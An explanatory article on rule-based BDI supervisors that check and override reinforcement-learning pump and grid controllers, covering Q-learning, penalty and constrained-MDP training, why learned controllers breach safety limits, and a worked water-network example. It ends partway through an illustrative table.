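# Symbolic Safety Supervision of Learned Controllers in Infrastructure

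## Learned controllers, symbolic agents and the loop that joins them

In symbolic safety supervision, a program that works from written rules checks the actions of a controller that has learned by trial and error to run physical plant. The learned controller, usually a neural network, proposes the next action, such as starting a pump, switching a power line or lowering a cooling set-point. The rule-based program, called the supervisor, compares the proposal with its rules and may replace it before the plant carries it out. Engineers and computer scientists have tried this on water networks, power grids, mobile antennas, traffic signals and cooling plants, some simulated and some real.

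Learned controllers are appealing largely because they can save money. Islam, Yao and colleagues report in *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks* that water distribution uses roughly 2–3% of UK electricity, mostly for pumping. Reinforcement learning can find schedules that move pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap. It is less dependable at keeping the plant within its safety limits, which are bounds on physical quantities such as a tank level or the loading of a power line. Trained controllers still cross these limits from time to time. The supervisor is there to catch such violations, and its specification is the full written set of limits and rules it enforces.

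### An example tank

A storage tank with one pump can show how the parts work. The tank's level runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and its safe band is 0.2 to 0.8. Customers draw between 0.04 and 0.10 every hour, and nobody knows the exact amount in advance. The pump adds 0.12 an hour when it is running. It receives an "on" or "off" command once an hour, and each command takes effect one hour later.

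Write x(t) for the level at hour t, d(t) for the demand during the hour that follows, and u(t) for the command given at hour t, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − d(t) + 0.12 · u(t−1)

The level rises by 0.02 to 0.08 an hour when the pump is running and falls by 0.04 to 0.10 an hour when it is idle. Because of the delay, the previous command determines what the pump does in the coming hour, so a command given now first shows in the level two hours later.

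Islam and colleagues set this safe band for the tanks of a simulated town. The simulator also keeps every level between hard bounds of 0.1 and 0.9. The flows and the delay are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning produces a controller through repeated trials. At each step, the learning program receives a description of the plant, called the state, and picks an action, which for the tank is "on" or "off". One step later, it receives the next state and a number, called the reward, that scores the result. For the tank, the reward could be the negative of the hour's electricity bill, minus a penalty whenever the level is outside the safe band. Nobody tells the program the correct action, which Bista (2026), in the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treats as a main difference from supervised learning, where every training example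 comes with its right answer.

The state has to contain whatever is needed to predict what comes next. For the tank, this includes the level, the command sent to the pump but not yet carried out, the electricity price and some recent demand. The pending command matters because two tanks at 0.36 will be at different levels an hour later if one pump is about to start and the other is about to stop. Islam and colleagues gave their controller the past six hours of demand and prices for a similar reason.

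The method maximises reward over a long stretch of time. Pumping at three in the morning costs money immediately but saves money at six in the evening, when a full tank lets the pump stay off through the most expensive hour. The method multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and adds up the discounted rewards to get the return. Islam and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward one day ahead counts for about 79% of an immediate one, and a reward one week ahead for about 18%.

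A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Many methods derive a policy from Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. Once the Q-values are right, the controller only has to compare the values of "on" and "off" and choose the action with the larger value.

In its simplest form the method keeps the Q-values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each action. Parmiggiani, Ferrando and Mascardi, in *Together Is Better!*, give the rule that corrects an entry after each trial:

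Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the table holds −10 for "off" in some state. The program tries "off" and receives a reward of −1 for that hour, and the best entry for the following state is −7. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the new estimate is −1 + 0.99 × (−7) = −7.93, and the entry moves a tenth of the way towards it, from −10 to about −9.79. Over many thousands of such corrections, a penalty comes to lower the entries for the much earlier actions that led to it.

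For this to work, the program must sometimes try actions that look inferior, since their entries may be wrong. Islam and colleagues began training with a 90% exploration rate and gradually reduced it to a minimum of 10%. Such random commands are seldom tolerable outside a simulator. As Bista points out, a network operator cannot overload a production network just to see what happens. Training therefore usually takes place on a model of the plant.

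Parmiggiani and colleagues distinguish exploration, when the program is still learning, from exploitation, when it only uses what it has learned. In the controllers considered here, the Q-values are fixed after training, and in operation the controller picks the action with the highest Q-value each hour. This matters for safety because a low tank during training produces a penalty that changes the policy, but a low tank in operation leaves the policy unchanged, so the controller will make the same choice the next time that state occurs.

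### Why the weights explain so little

Tables work only for small problems. The simulated town has seven tanks, and if each tank's level can take a hundred distinguishable values, there are 100^7 combinations of levels, before counting demand and prices. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a calculation in many layers (hence "deep"). The network takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training gradually adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights.

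Islam and colleagues used a variant with the name double duelling deep Q-network, or D3QN. It computes two quantities, a value V(s) for the state as a whole and an advantage A(s, a) for each action, and combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean A(s, a)

If V is −8 and the advantages of "on" and "off" are 3 and 1, their mean is 2 and the Q-values are −7 and −9. Without subtracting the mean, V and the advantages would be ambiguous, because adding a constant to every advantage and subtracting it from V would give the same Q-values. The training program estimates future reward with a second copy of the network, which it refreshes only every few steps. Without this copy, each correction would also shift the target of the next one.

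An engineer can audit a table of Q-values row by row. If the row for a level of 0.25 and an idle pump scores "off" above "on", the engineer can see the mistake and correct that one entry. A network has no separate entry for each state, and none of its weights stands for a tank level or a safety limit. A single weight typically affects the Q-values of a great many states, so changing it to repair the choice at 0.25 will alter choices elsewhere. In practice, people find out what the controller does in a given state by feeding it that state. Levels, demands and prices vary continuously, so such tests cover only a sample of the possible states.

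*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight partner agencies, raises the same difficulty for operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. It says that deep learning systems "often operate opaquely" and leaves open whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for such settings. A supervisor avoids this problem because it can check an action without knowing why the network chose it.

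### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The supervisor in the pump-scheduling work comes from an older line of AI research, in which programmers write knowledge as explicit symbols. It is a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions based on its beliefs, desires and intentions. The model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning in the 1980s, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff pioneered its use in software.

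The psychological words are names for data structures. A belief is a stored fact, such as level(0.36), which may come from a sensor, a message or the program itself. A desire, or goal, is a condition the program is meant to bring about, such as a level inside the safe band. An intention is a goal the program has committed to, together with the plan it is carrying out to achieve it. The program takes its plans from a plan library that the programmer writes beforehand.

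Rao and Georgeff (1995) addressed early criticism from two sides. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that a program needs all three of beliefs, desires and intentions, while sociologists and some researchers in distributed AI doubted that the three were sufficient. The learned controller matches the decision theorists' position because it works without intentions. It compares Q-values afresh each hour and carries over only the state from the hour before. An intention such as "refill to 0.55" can stay in force for several hours, so that the pump does not switch on and off around a threshold.

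Rao set out an abstract programming language for BDI agents, AgentSpeak(L), in 1996, and Jason is a widely used interpreter for it. A plan in this language has three parts. The triggering event says what sets the plan off, for instance a new belief or a new goal. The context condition is a logical test on the current beliefs. The body is the sequence of steps to execute. Here is one for the example tank:

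```
// Illustration only: a plan for the example tank
+proposal(Hour, off) : level(L) & L < 0.40 & pump(off)
    <- command(on).
```

The part before the colon is the triggering event, the arrival of a new belief that the learned controller proposes "off" for this hour. The belief includes the hour because a second "off" in a row would otherwise repeat an old belief and trigger nothing. The context condition holds if the level is under 0.40 and the pump will be idle in the coming hour. The body, after the arrow, sends "on" to the pump. The threshold is 0.40 because of the delay. If "off" goes through while the pump is idle, two hours of the highest demand can lower the level by 0.20 before any later command has an effect. A full supervisor would also need plans for the upper limit and for a pump that is already running.

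### One reasoning cycle

Jason runs such a program as a loop, and each pass is a reasoning cycle. Suppose that at hour 14 the level is 0.36, the pump is idle, electricity is expensive, and the controller proposes "off". The level, pump state and proposal enter the belief base as level(0.36), pump(off) and proposal(14, off), and each new belief adds an event to a queue.

Jason takes the event +proposal(14, off) from the queue and looks for plans with a matching trigger. The plan above matches if Hour stands for 14, which makes it relevant but not yet applicable, in the terms of Parmiggiani and colleagues. Jason then tests the context condition against the belief base. L takes the value 0.36, which is below 0.40, and the pump is idle, so the condition holds and the plan is applicable. Jason creates an intention from the plan and these values, and executes one step of it, command(on). The plan's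 body has no further steps, so the intention ends.

If demand is 0.08 in the first hour and 0.09 in the second, the level falls to 0.28 and then, with the pump running, rises to 0.31. If "off" had gone through, the level would have fallen to 0.19 in the second hour, below the safe band.

The order of plans in the library matters because, as the Jason tutorial explains, the interpreter uses the first plan whose context holds. A supervisor therefore needs a last plan with no context condition, such as `+proposal(Hour, A) <- command(A).`, which passes on whatever the controller proposed. If this plan came first, it would match every proposal and the safety plan would never run. Without it, no plan would apply to a harmless proposal, and the pump would get no command that hour. The tutorial describes a similar case, in which an agent that lacks a plan for Mondays loses its goal on the first Monday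 and does nothing from then on.

Jason executes one step of an intention per cycle, so longer plans take many cycles. It can handle new events between steps, so an agent in the middle of a refill still responds to a burst pipe. The agent can pursue several intentions at once, and a plan can drop an intention when the belief behind it disappears. Each belief also carries a label for its source. The tutorial shows why this matters with an agent that acts only on news from "sincere" senders. A malicious agent can first send a message saying that it is sincere and then send false news. To prevent this, the receiving agent can accept a belief about a sender's sincerity only if the receiving agent itself is the source. In a plant, the same labels could distinguish a level measured by a sensor from one reported by another program.

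According to the Jason FAQ, an agent by default starts its next cycle as soon as the last one ends. Jason also has a synchronous mode, in which all agents start each cycle together. If a plant takes commands once an hour, the agent has time to run many cycles between commands.

### The supervised control loop

Islam and colleagues joined a D3QN controller to a Jason agent in a loop that turns once per simulated hour:

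1. The plant reports its state. Here the plant is EPANET, a hydraulic simulator, which returns tank levels and energy use; in a real network, sensors would do this.
2. The learned controller computes its Q-values and proposes the action with the highest. There are five groups of pumps, each on or off, and so 32 possible actions.
3. The supervisor receives the same state together with the proposal, and runs through its plans.
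4. It either accepts the proposal or overrides it, which means that it sends a fallback action to the plant in place of the rejected one.
5. The plant carries out the chosen action for an hour, and the loop begins again from the new state.

(Islam and colleagues themselves use "fallback" for the opposite case, in which no rule applies and the agent lets the proposal through.)

The supervisor needs only the state and the controller's proposed action, so an operator could replace the network with a newer one, or with a conventional program, without changing the supervisor. The controller receives no signal when the supervisor overrides it. Its later inputs show only a plant state that its own choice would not have produced. Because its weights no longer change, it may propose the same bad action every evening and be overridden each time.

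Both programs in the loop depend on the same measurements, so one faulty sensor can cause both to fail. If a level sensor sticks at 0.5, the controller proposes an action based on that reading and the supervisor approves it based on the same reading, while the tank runs dry. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep alternative sensors for checking an AI system's outputs, and the advice applies equally to a supervisor.

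Symbolic rules can also add safety knowledge to the policy earlier, during training. Parmiggiani and colleagues wrote a learning program in Jason that stores its Q-values as beliefs, and added a teacher agent that sends it preset values for particular state-action pairs. For those pairs, the learner records the teacher's value and ignores its own experience. This method requires a table of Q-values, because a neural network has no single entry for a teacher to overwrite. With a deep controller, it is much simpler to leave the policy alone and check its outputs.

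Even then, designs differ in which component makes the final decision. Islam and colleagues contrast their design with an earlier one by Al Shukairi and Cardoso for simulated self-driving cars, in which a third component mediates between the learned model and the BDI agent. In the pump loop, the BDI agent makes the final decision. Other supervisors also check proposals before they reach the plant but are not BDI agents. They include shields, which engineers compute from a formal model of the plant, and the Simplex architecture, which hands control to a simpler, trusted controller.

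### Interlocks

Plants had automatic protection long before they had learned controllers. An interlock triggers a fixed response when a fixed condition is met. For example, a float switch near the top of a tank cuts power to the pump, whatever command the pump has received. Engineers build such protection into relay-style programs (ladder logic) or into separate safety instrumented systems, which CISA and its partners classify as automation without machine learning.

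A single supervisor rule is similar to this. The plan for the example tank would fit into a few rungs of ladder logic. The BDI agent adds access to the proposal before it takes effect, an order of preference among many rules, and intentions that last for hours. The float switch acts only when the water reaches it, by which time the tank has left its safe band, while the supervisor can refuse the command that would have brought it there. But the switch needs no forecast and no program that somebody has to keep up to date, and it still works when the computer is off.

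Adding a supervisor therefore does not justify removing the interlocks. CISA and its partners ask for failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and for thresholds for doing so. They also advise keeping a human in the loop when AI controls equipment, a requirement that a purely automatic supervisor does not meet.

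## Why trained controllers break safety limits in operation

Over a simulated test week, the pump controller of Islam and colleagues kept tank levels inside the safe band 76% of the time, a figure known as the compliance rate. Training had penalized the controller for levels outside the band. Such a result can come from the goal that engineers set for training, from errors in learning, or from differences between the simulator and the plant.

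### Penalties worth paying

Most designers write a safety limit into the reward as a penalty. Islam and colleagues add two scores:

r = w₁ · (cost score) + w₂ · (safety score)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The safety score is 0 inside the band and falls linearly to −1 when the tank is empty or full. A level x below the band is therefore penalized by (0.2 − x)/0.2.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the example tank is approaching an expensive evening hour. If the pump stays off, the level falls to 0.18 for an hour, below the limit of 0.2, and the operator saves 0.2 in normalised electricity cost. The penalty is (0.2 − 0.18)/0.2 = 0.1. After weighting, the penalty is 0.05 and the saving is 0.10, so breaking the limit increases the reward by 0.05. The breach is therefore the optimal action under this reward, and even a perfectly trained controller would choose it.

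A heavier safety weight makes the breaches shallower. With a safety weight (w₂) of 0.8 and a cost weight (w₁) of 0.2, the dip to 0.18 loses 0.08 and gains only 0.04, so it no longer raises the total reward. A dip to 0.195 still does, because it loses only 0.02 for the same gain. In general, a one-hour breach raises the reward whenever its depth is less than 0.2 · (w₁/w₂) · saving, which is above zero as long as cost has any weight at all. This is because the penalty rises from zero at the limit, while an hour without pumping saves the same amount however shallow the breach. A fixed penalty for every hour outside the band would prevent this, but the designer would have to set it above the largest saving that any breach could bring.

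Rewards for real plants have the same shape. Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022), in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, published a simulator and three years of operating data from a water utility that keeps at least 3 metres of water in its 10-metre tanks as a reserve. Their reward deducts 10 points per metre below that level, down to 2 metres. The same sum includes terms for pump efficiency, switching and water quality. They do not assume that this reward leads to the best policy, and they warn that a reward has to balance goals that may conflict.

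The trade-off between meeting constraints and saving money has also been measured. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023), a pump controller trained only on constraints improved the constraint score by 93% over the baseline, across 330 cases from a network's history. A version also trained to save money improved it by 87%. The remaining violations thus almost doubled, from 7% to 13% of the baseline, while the financial result went from a 1.1% loss to a 0.2% saving.

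### Limits that hold on average

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, takes safety out of the reward and makes it a separate condition. Let c(s, a) be 1 for each hour outside the safe band and 0 otherwise. (The literature calls c a cost, which has nothing to do with the electricity bill.) The training program then has to

maximise E[Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

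Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, and d is the permitted total of violations. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning.

The condition limits an average total, but an operator usually wants a stricter limit. If d is 2 hours a week and there is no discounting, a controller that keeps the level in the band for nine weeks and then spends 20 hours outside it in the tenth exactly meets the condition. A limit on every hour would require c to be 0 at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such instantaneous constraints as hard to learn, and note that engineers often enforce them with an external safety filter. Setting d to zero would in theory have the same effect as limiting every hour, because violations are never negative and so cannot cancel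 out. In practice, the training program estimates the average from a limited number of simulated runs and meets the limit only approximately.

The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method. Write J for the expected return and J_c for the expected total of violations. The method combines them into one quantity,

L = J − λ · (J_c − d)

and alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current value of the multiplier λ, and then corrects λ:

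λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d))

If the limit is 2, the controller has averaged 6, λ is 1 and the step size η is 0.035, then λ rises to 1.14. The penalty for each hour outside the band is now 1.14 instead of 1. When the average drops below 2, λ falls again. The program is still maximising a reward that includes a penalty, and the method only sets the size of that penalty automatically. Because the method raises the penalty only after violations have occurred, Yang, Wang and colleagues call it a "post-violation remedial" approach in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*.

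In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such training meets its limits. They compared a fixed multiplier with two automatic update rules on eight simulated robot tasks with two limits each. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the average total of violations at the end of training was above the limit. Many of the misses were small. The largest was in a navigation task with a limit of 10, where training with one update rule ended at 27.47. The resulting controller earned a return of 22.34, compared with 6.62 for the controller trained with the other update rule, which kept the limit, so there was much to gain from violating it. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the rule that failed, and a better one may exist, but they conclude that Lagrangian methods are "not strict constraint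 enforcers by design".

Some training methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it too concerns the average. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that after each training step

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ caps the change in the policy per step, and ε is the largest expected effect, in any state, of taking one action from the new policy instead of the old. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 · ε. The discounted total of hours outside the band can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee is empty once ε passes 0.07.

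The most informative test for infrastructure is *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a power-grid benchmark developed with grid operators. A controller runs a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps, and the main score is the survival rate, the share of the month for which the grid stays in operation. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations and 20 lines, controllers had 50 switching actions to choose from. PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, reached a survival rate of 0.74. DQN, a simpler version of the pump controller's D3QN, reached 0.07. Both learned from a weighted sum that gave line overloads and economic cost the same weight, 0.3, and the unconstrained controllers broke the overload limits.

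Marchesini and colleagues then trained PPO with the Lagrangian method under two alternative constraints. One allowed no unmet demand and no cut-off parts of the grid, and the other capped the total of overloads and resulting disconnections. The controller did not learn to run the grid effectively under either constraint, and it still frequently exceeded the thresholds. Its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained controllers. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constrained problem was too hard to optimise. Making the controller do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity helped far more, raising PPO's survival rate from 74% to 99% and DQN's from 7% to 86%. Even with such rules, no controller that used switching actions survived for more than 29% of the month on the larger grids.

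Constrained training succeeds on some problems. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for V2G-Enabled Electric Vehicle Aggregators*, a constrained method scheduled car charging using data from Dutch business car parks. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning and rule-based policies, came close to the optimum computed offline, and did well in scenarios outside its training. Car charging may well be easier to control than a grid, where one switching action can overload a distant line.

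### Errors in the estimated values

A controller can also break a limit because it misjudges an action. Q-values are estimates, and the rule that corrects them always takes the largest estimate for the next state. Suppose "on" and "off" are both truly worth −8, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is −7 in three cases out of four and −9 in the fourth, so it averages −7.5, half a point too high. With the 32 actions of the simulated town, the largest estimate would almost certainly be −7.

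The correction rule then passes this excess on to earlier states. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate bounds for positive and negative errors and found that positive errors can grow through the maximisation step, while negative ones obey a tighter bound. This is indirect evidence, because a difference between two upper bounds need not show up in every training run. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that, in a simple test problem, the overestimate is at least of the order of σ · √(k · log k)/√n, where k is the number of actions, n is the number of training episodes and σ is the amount by which rewards vary. By this formula, halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

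Errors in a controller's value estimates cause harm when they change the order of the actions, because the controller only compares them. If "on" is worth −7.0 and "off" −7.2 in a nearly empty tank, an error of +0.3 on "off" raises its estimate to −6.9, which is enough to keep the pump idle. Such errors are likely to be largest near the safety limits, where they matter most, because a controller that mostly keeps its limits has little experience of states close to them. Training on logged data makes this worse. Human operators seldom let a tank run low, so their records contain few outcomes that could correct an overly optimistic estimate for a low tank.

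Islam and colleagues chose D3QN partly because it overestimates action values less than its predecessors. It does this through double Q-learning, which can underestimate them instead. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reports that in tests with large numbers of actions, double Q-learning underestimated the values, while most of the other existing methods overestimated them.

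Constrained training compares an estimated total of violations with a fixed limit, so the estimates must be accurate in size as well as in order, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out. Because the program looks for the smallest estimate, it tends to choose ones that chance errors have made too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested this for Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method. They compared the estimates with true values, obtained by averaging over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently and significantly too low in various environments, which made dangerous states look safe. They reduced the violations by storing unsafe states from earlier runs and adding an extra cost near them. Their measurements come from the training phase, but any errors that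 remain when training ends are still present when the policy goes into operation.

### Conditions absent from training

A network produces Q-values for any input, even one unlike anything in its training, and its output doesn't show which values are extrapolations. Suppose the controller of the example tank has learned to start the idle pump when the level is 0.40, which is enough for the highest demand it has seen, 0.10 an hour. Then a main bursts and the draw rises to 0.15. The level falls to 0.25 before the pump starts, then to 0.22 and 0.19 with the pump running. The controller has done what worked in training, but the tank leaves its band in the third hour.

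The harm from unfamiliar conditions depends on how far they are from a controller's training conditions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a heating controller ran in simulated buildings with poorer insulation than the one it had trained on. Temperatures typically missed the comfort range by only about 0.1°C, but energy use rose. Even in the original building, the largest violations came at the beginning and end of the heating season, when sunshine affects the rooms more. Poorer insulation is a mild change. Sensor drift and fouling in chiller plants, or line outages in power grids, can take a controller further from its training conditions. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on building climate control, cites surveys that found learned controllers brittle across seasons and buildings. It also tests transfer between summer and winter and between Stockholm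 and Arizona, and reports that a method that learned a physics-based model of the building held up substantially better than the alternatives.

### Simulators that differ from the plant

Even under ordinary conditions, a controller trained in a simulator has learned the simulator's behaviour, including its simplifications. In the simulated town, for example, hard bounds keep every tank level away from 0 and 1, where the penalty would reach its maximum. At the lower bound of 0.1, the penalty is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.5, so the controller never received more than half the maximum penalty during training, and no tank ran dry.

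Perfect forecasts are another common simplification in training. The building controller in *Counter-Dyna* (2026) trained with a simulator that jumped to a new operating point at the start of every episode, and with perfect forecasts, which no real building has. A controller whose forecasts are never wrong in training has little reason to learn a margin for error, so it can let a room or a tank approach the limit.

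Fitting the simulator to measured data helps, but the fitted parameters can be wrong. During the home-heating trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), some of the building model's parameters drifted to unrealistic values as it adapted to incoming data. The coefficient for solar heating became negative, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. The unrealistic values caused prediction errors, but the controller still saved a significant amount of energy because the model's physical structure ruled out erratic behaviour.

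A simplified simulator can also be good enough. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simple thermal model calibrated with measurements from a real building. Over a two-month cooling season in that building, the controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. This relative figure doesn't show how often the temperature was outside its limits. Because the effect of mismatch varies, engineers have to measure the risk on the plant in question.

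### Hidden state and delayed effects

Sometimes the controller lacks the information it needs to tell a safe action from an unsafe one. In the example tank, this happens if the controller's input omits the pending command. Suppose the level is 0.36, demand is at its highest and the controller proposes "off". If the pump is about to start, the level goes to 0.38 and then to 0.28, which is safe. If the pump stays idle, the level drops to 0.26 and then to 0.16, which is unsafe. The controller cannot tell these cases apart, so it will learn whichever action had the better average result in training, and that action will be wrong in one of the cases.

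The heat stored in a building's walls and floors is a hidden state of this kind, since ordinary room thermometers do not measure it. According to *ADAPT*, this storage delays the effect of an action, and standard training methods link the action to its delayed result only indirectly. Under familiar conditions, *ADAPT*'s method of predicting the building's response reduced occupant discomfort by 30.2% compared with the strongest alternative. Better handling of delay probably explains part of this, though the method also differs from the alternatives in other ways. For their water utility, Donâncio and colleagues gave the controller some memory by adding the previous pump action, each pump's running time and a record of whether the tank had fallen below a certain level that day.

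Islam and colleagues evaluated the learned controller on six tanks. Its compliance rate was lowest on Tank 4, at 61%, which they attribute to rapid changes in level combined with a time lag.

Discounting makes delayed harm count for less in training. Marchesini and colleagues tried several discount factors for their grid controllers and settled on 0.9. With five-minute steps, a penalty one hour away counts 0.9^12, or about 28%, as much as an immediate one. A controller can therefore avoid most of the training penalty for an overload by delaying it an hour.

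### Are learned policies inherently random?

Islam and colleagues say learned policies still produce occasional violations because they are "inherently stochastic", meaning that they involve chance. This explanation does not fit their own controller well, which always picks the action with the highest of its fixed Q-values and so repeats any mistake whenever the same state recurs.

Violations can look random even when the controller follows a fixed rule. Demand varies and sensors are noisy, so the tank reaches the troublesome state on some days and not on others. Some violations may also have come from exploration left over from training. Islam and colleagues do not state whether the controller still took random actions in the test week. If it did so at the final training rate of 10%, about 17 of the 168 hourly commands would have been random, and each could have pushed a tank out of its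 band for several hours.

Random action choice better explains violations by some other algorithms. PPO learns a probability for each action and may draw from these probabilities in operation. In a CMDP, randomness can even be part of the best solution, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. Suppose one pump schedule saves more money but spends 4 hours a week outside the band, while another spends none. If the limit is an average of 2 hours a week, an operator with only these two schedules saves the most by tossing a coin each week to choose between them. Violations then average 2 hours a week, but about half the weeks have 4 hours.

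Engineers can test whether randomness in the policy caused an unsafe action by feeding the recorded state back into the controller several times. If the controller proposes the same action each time, removing the randomness will not prevent it.

### What better training can change

More data and better algorithms reduce errors in the Q-values, though with diminishing returns. Designers can also widen the range of training conditions, calibrate the simulator, and give the controller a longer history or more sensors. These measures work for problems that somebody has anticipated. For example, engineers can add burst mains to a simulator if they think of them, but training in that simulator will not prepare the controller for faults they left out.

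Better learning does not reduce the trade-off between safety and running costs. If a dip to 0.18 increases the total reward, a better learner will find it more reliably. The remedy is to change the reward, but a heavier penalty usually raises running costs. Constrained training replaces guessed penalty weights with an explicit limit, but that limit usually applies to an average, so a controller that fully satisfies it can still spend some hours outside the band.

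Training also ends before operation begins, so it cannot account for a limit that the operator changes afterwards. It cannot remove the uncertainty in tomorrow's demand either, but it can teach the controller to keep a margin for that uncertainty, such as by starting the example tank's idle pump at 0.40.

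## A belief-desire-intention agent over a pump scheduler in a simulated water network

Over a simulated week, Islam and colleagues' BDI supervisor raised the pump controller's compliance rate from 76% to 85%, while the normalised cost of electricity rose by about 30%. Compliance improved from 64% to 94% for one tank but fell from 98% to 83% for another.

### The simulated town

The town is D-Town, a benchmark that began as a competition problem. *The Battle of the Water Networks II* (Salomons, Ostfeld and colleagues, 2012) asked engineers to upgrade the water network of a growing municipality. *The Battle of the Water Networks II (BWN-II)* (Marchi, Salomons and colleagues, 2014) compared the fourteen entries and described a network of 399 junctions, 443 pipes, 11 pumps, 7 storage tanks, 5 valves and one reservoir. Islam and colleagues count 400 junctions and divide them among five demand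 zones, each with a main tank and one of the five pump groups that the controller switches.

EPANET stops outflow from a tank at its minimum level and inflow at its maximum, according to *The Network Model*, a chapter of the simulator's manual. A tank that has dropped to its hard bound of 0.1 therefore supplies no water until the pumps refill it. Its recorded level stays at 0.1, and the shortage appears as low pressure at the junctions. Islam and colleagues measured tank levels and cost but not pressure, so their results do not show whether customers received enough water. They plan to add pressure limits.

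### What the controller proposes

Islam and colleagues set the controller's window of demand and prices to six hours by tuning. Its 32 actions are numbered from 0 to 31, and the five binary digits of each number are the commands to the five pump groups. Action 22, for instance, is 10110 in binary, which starts the first, third and fourth groups and stops the other two.

Total reward per episode levelled off after 600 to 700 training episodes. Islam and colleagues do not report how the reward weighted safety against cost, although this weighting largely determines how many violations a supervisor will find.

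*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth, 2020) describes an earlier learned controller for D-Town with a narrower task. It is a duelling deep Q-network trained to set pump speeds for one fixed pattern of demand at a time. Half of its score came from the share of junctions with acceptable pressure. The rest rewarded efficient pumping and penalised flow into or out of the tanks. The score therefore did not reward filling the tanks at night to save on pumping the next day. On D-Town, the controller reached at most about 98% of a conventional optimiser's score. Islam and colleagues cite this work as pump scheduling with better cost efficiency than conventional optimisation. That overstates it, since Hajgató and colleagues expressly left scheduling out.

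### Four tiers of rules

The Jason agent has beliefs about the tank levels, the demand and the state of each pump group, which are updated every hour from EPANET's results. Its rules are grouped into four tiers, and it acts on the first tier that applies.

The agent's first priority is to correct any tank that is already outside its safe band. It orders whatever pump command will bring the tank back, regardless of the proposal.

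If no tank is in violation, the agent examines recent trends and intervenes when a projected level would leave an "anticipatory safety range". Islam and colleagues do not give the limits of this range or say how many hours ahead the agent projects.

When neither of these tiers applies, the agent considers demand. For example, it may pump more in a zone where demand is high. Islam and colleagues say this tier is meant to distribute water better, so it can override the controller when no safety limit is involved.

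In all other cases the agent accepts the proposal and sends it on unchanged. This last tier is meant to preserve the controller's savings, which it can do only in hours when the other three tiers are inactive.

Islam and colleagues write that anticipation applies if "no violation is present", which could mean in the zone concerned or anywhere in the town. The difference could matter a good deal, because on the second reading a violation in one tank would switch off anticipation for all the others. With the supervisor running, Tank 4 alone was outside its band for 38% of the week, so on that reading anticipation would have been off for at least that long.

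The controller runs in Python and Jason in Java, and they exchange states and actions through files. This is fast enough for hourly commands, but Islam and colleagues want a quicker connection for longer or more frequent simulations.

### An invented hour

The following hour is an illustration, not part of the test. It applies the tiers separately to each zone. The anticipation rule draws a straight line through the last two levels and extends it two hours ahead:

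projected level = level now + 2 · (level now − level an hour ago)

It intervenes if the result is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

At three o'clock on a weekday afternoon, the controller proposes action 16 (10000 in binary), which runs only the first pump group. Electricity at that hour costs 27.68 cents per kilowatt-hour under the competition's tariff, about four times the night rate of 6.72 cents.

| Pump group | Level an hour ago | Level now | Demand | Proposal | Tier that applies | Command |
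|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 | normal | on | acceptance | on |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | normal | off | correction | on |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.31 | normal | off | anticipation | on |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.55 | high | off | demand | on |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | normal | off | acceptance | off |

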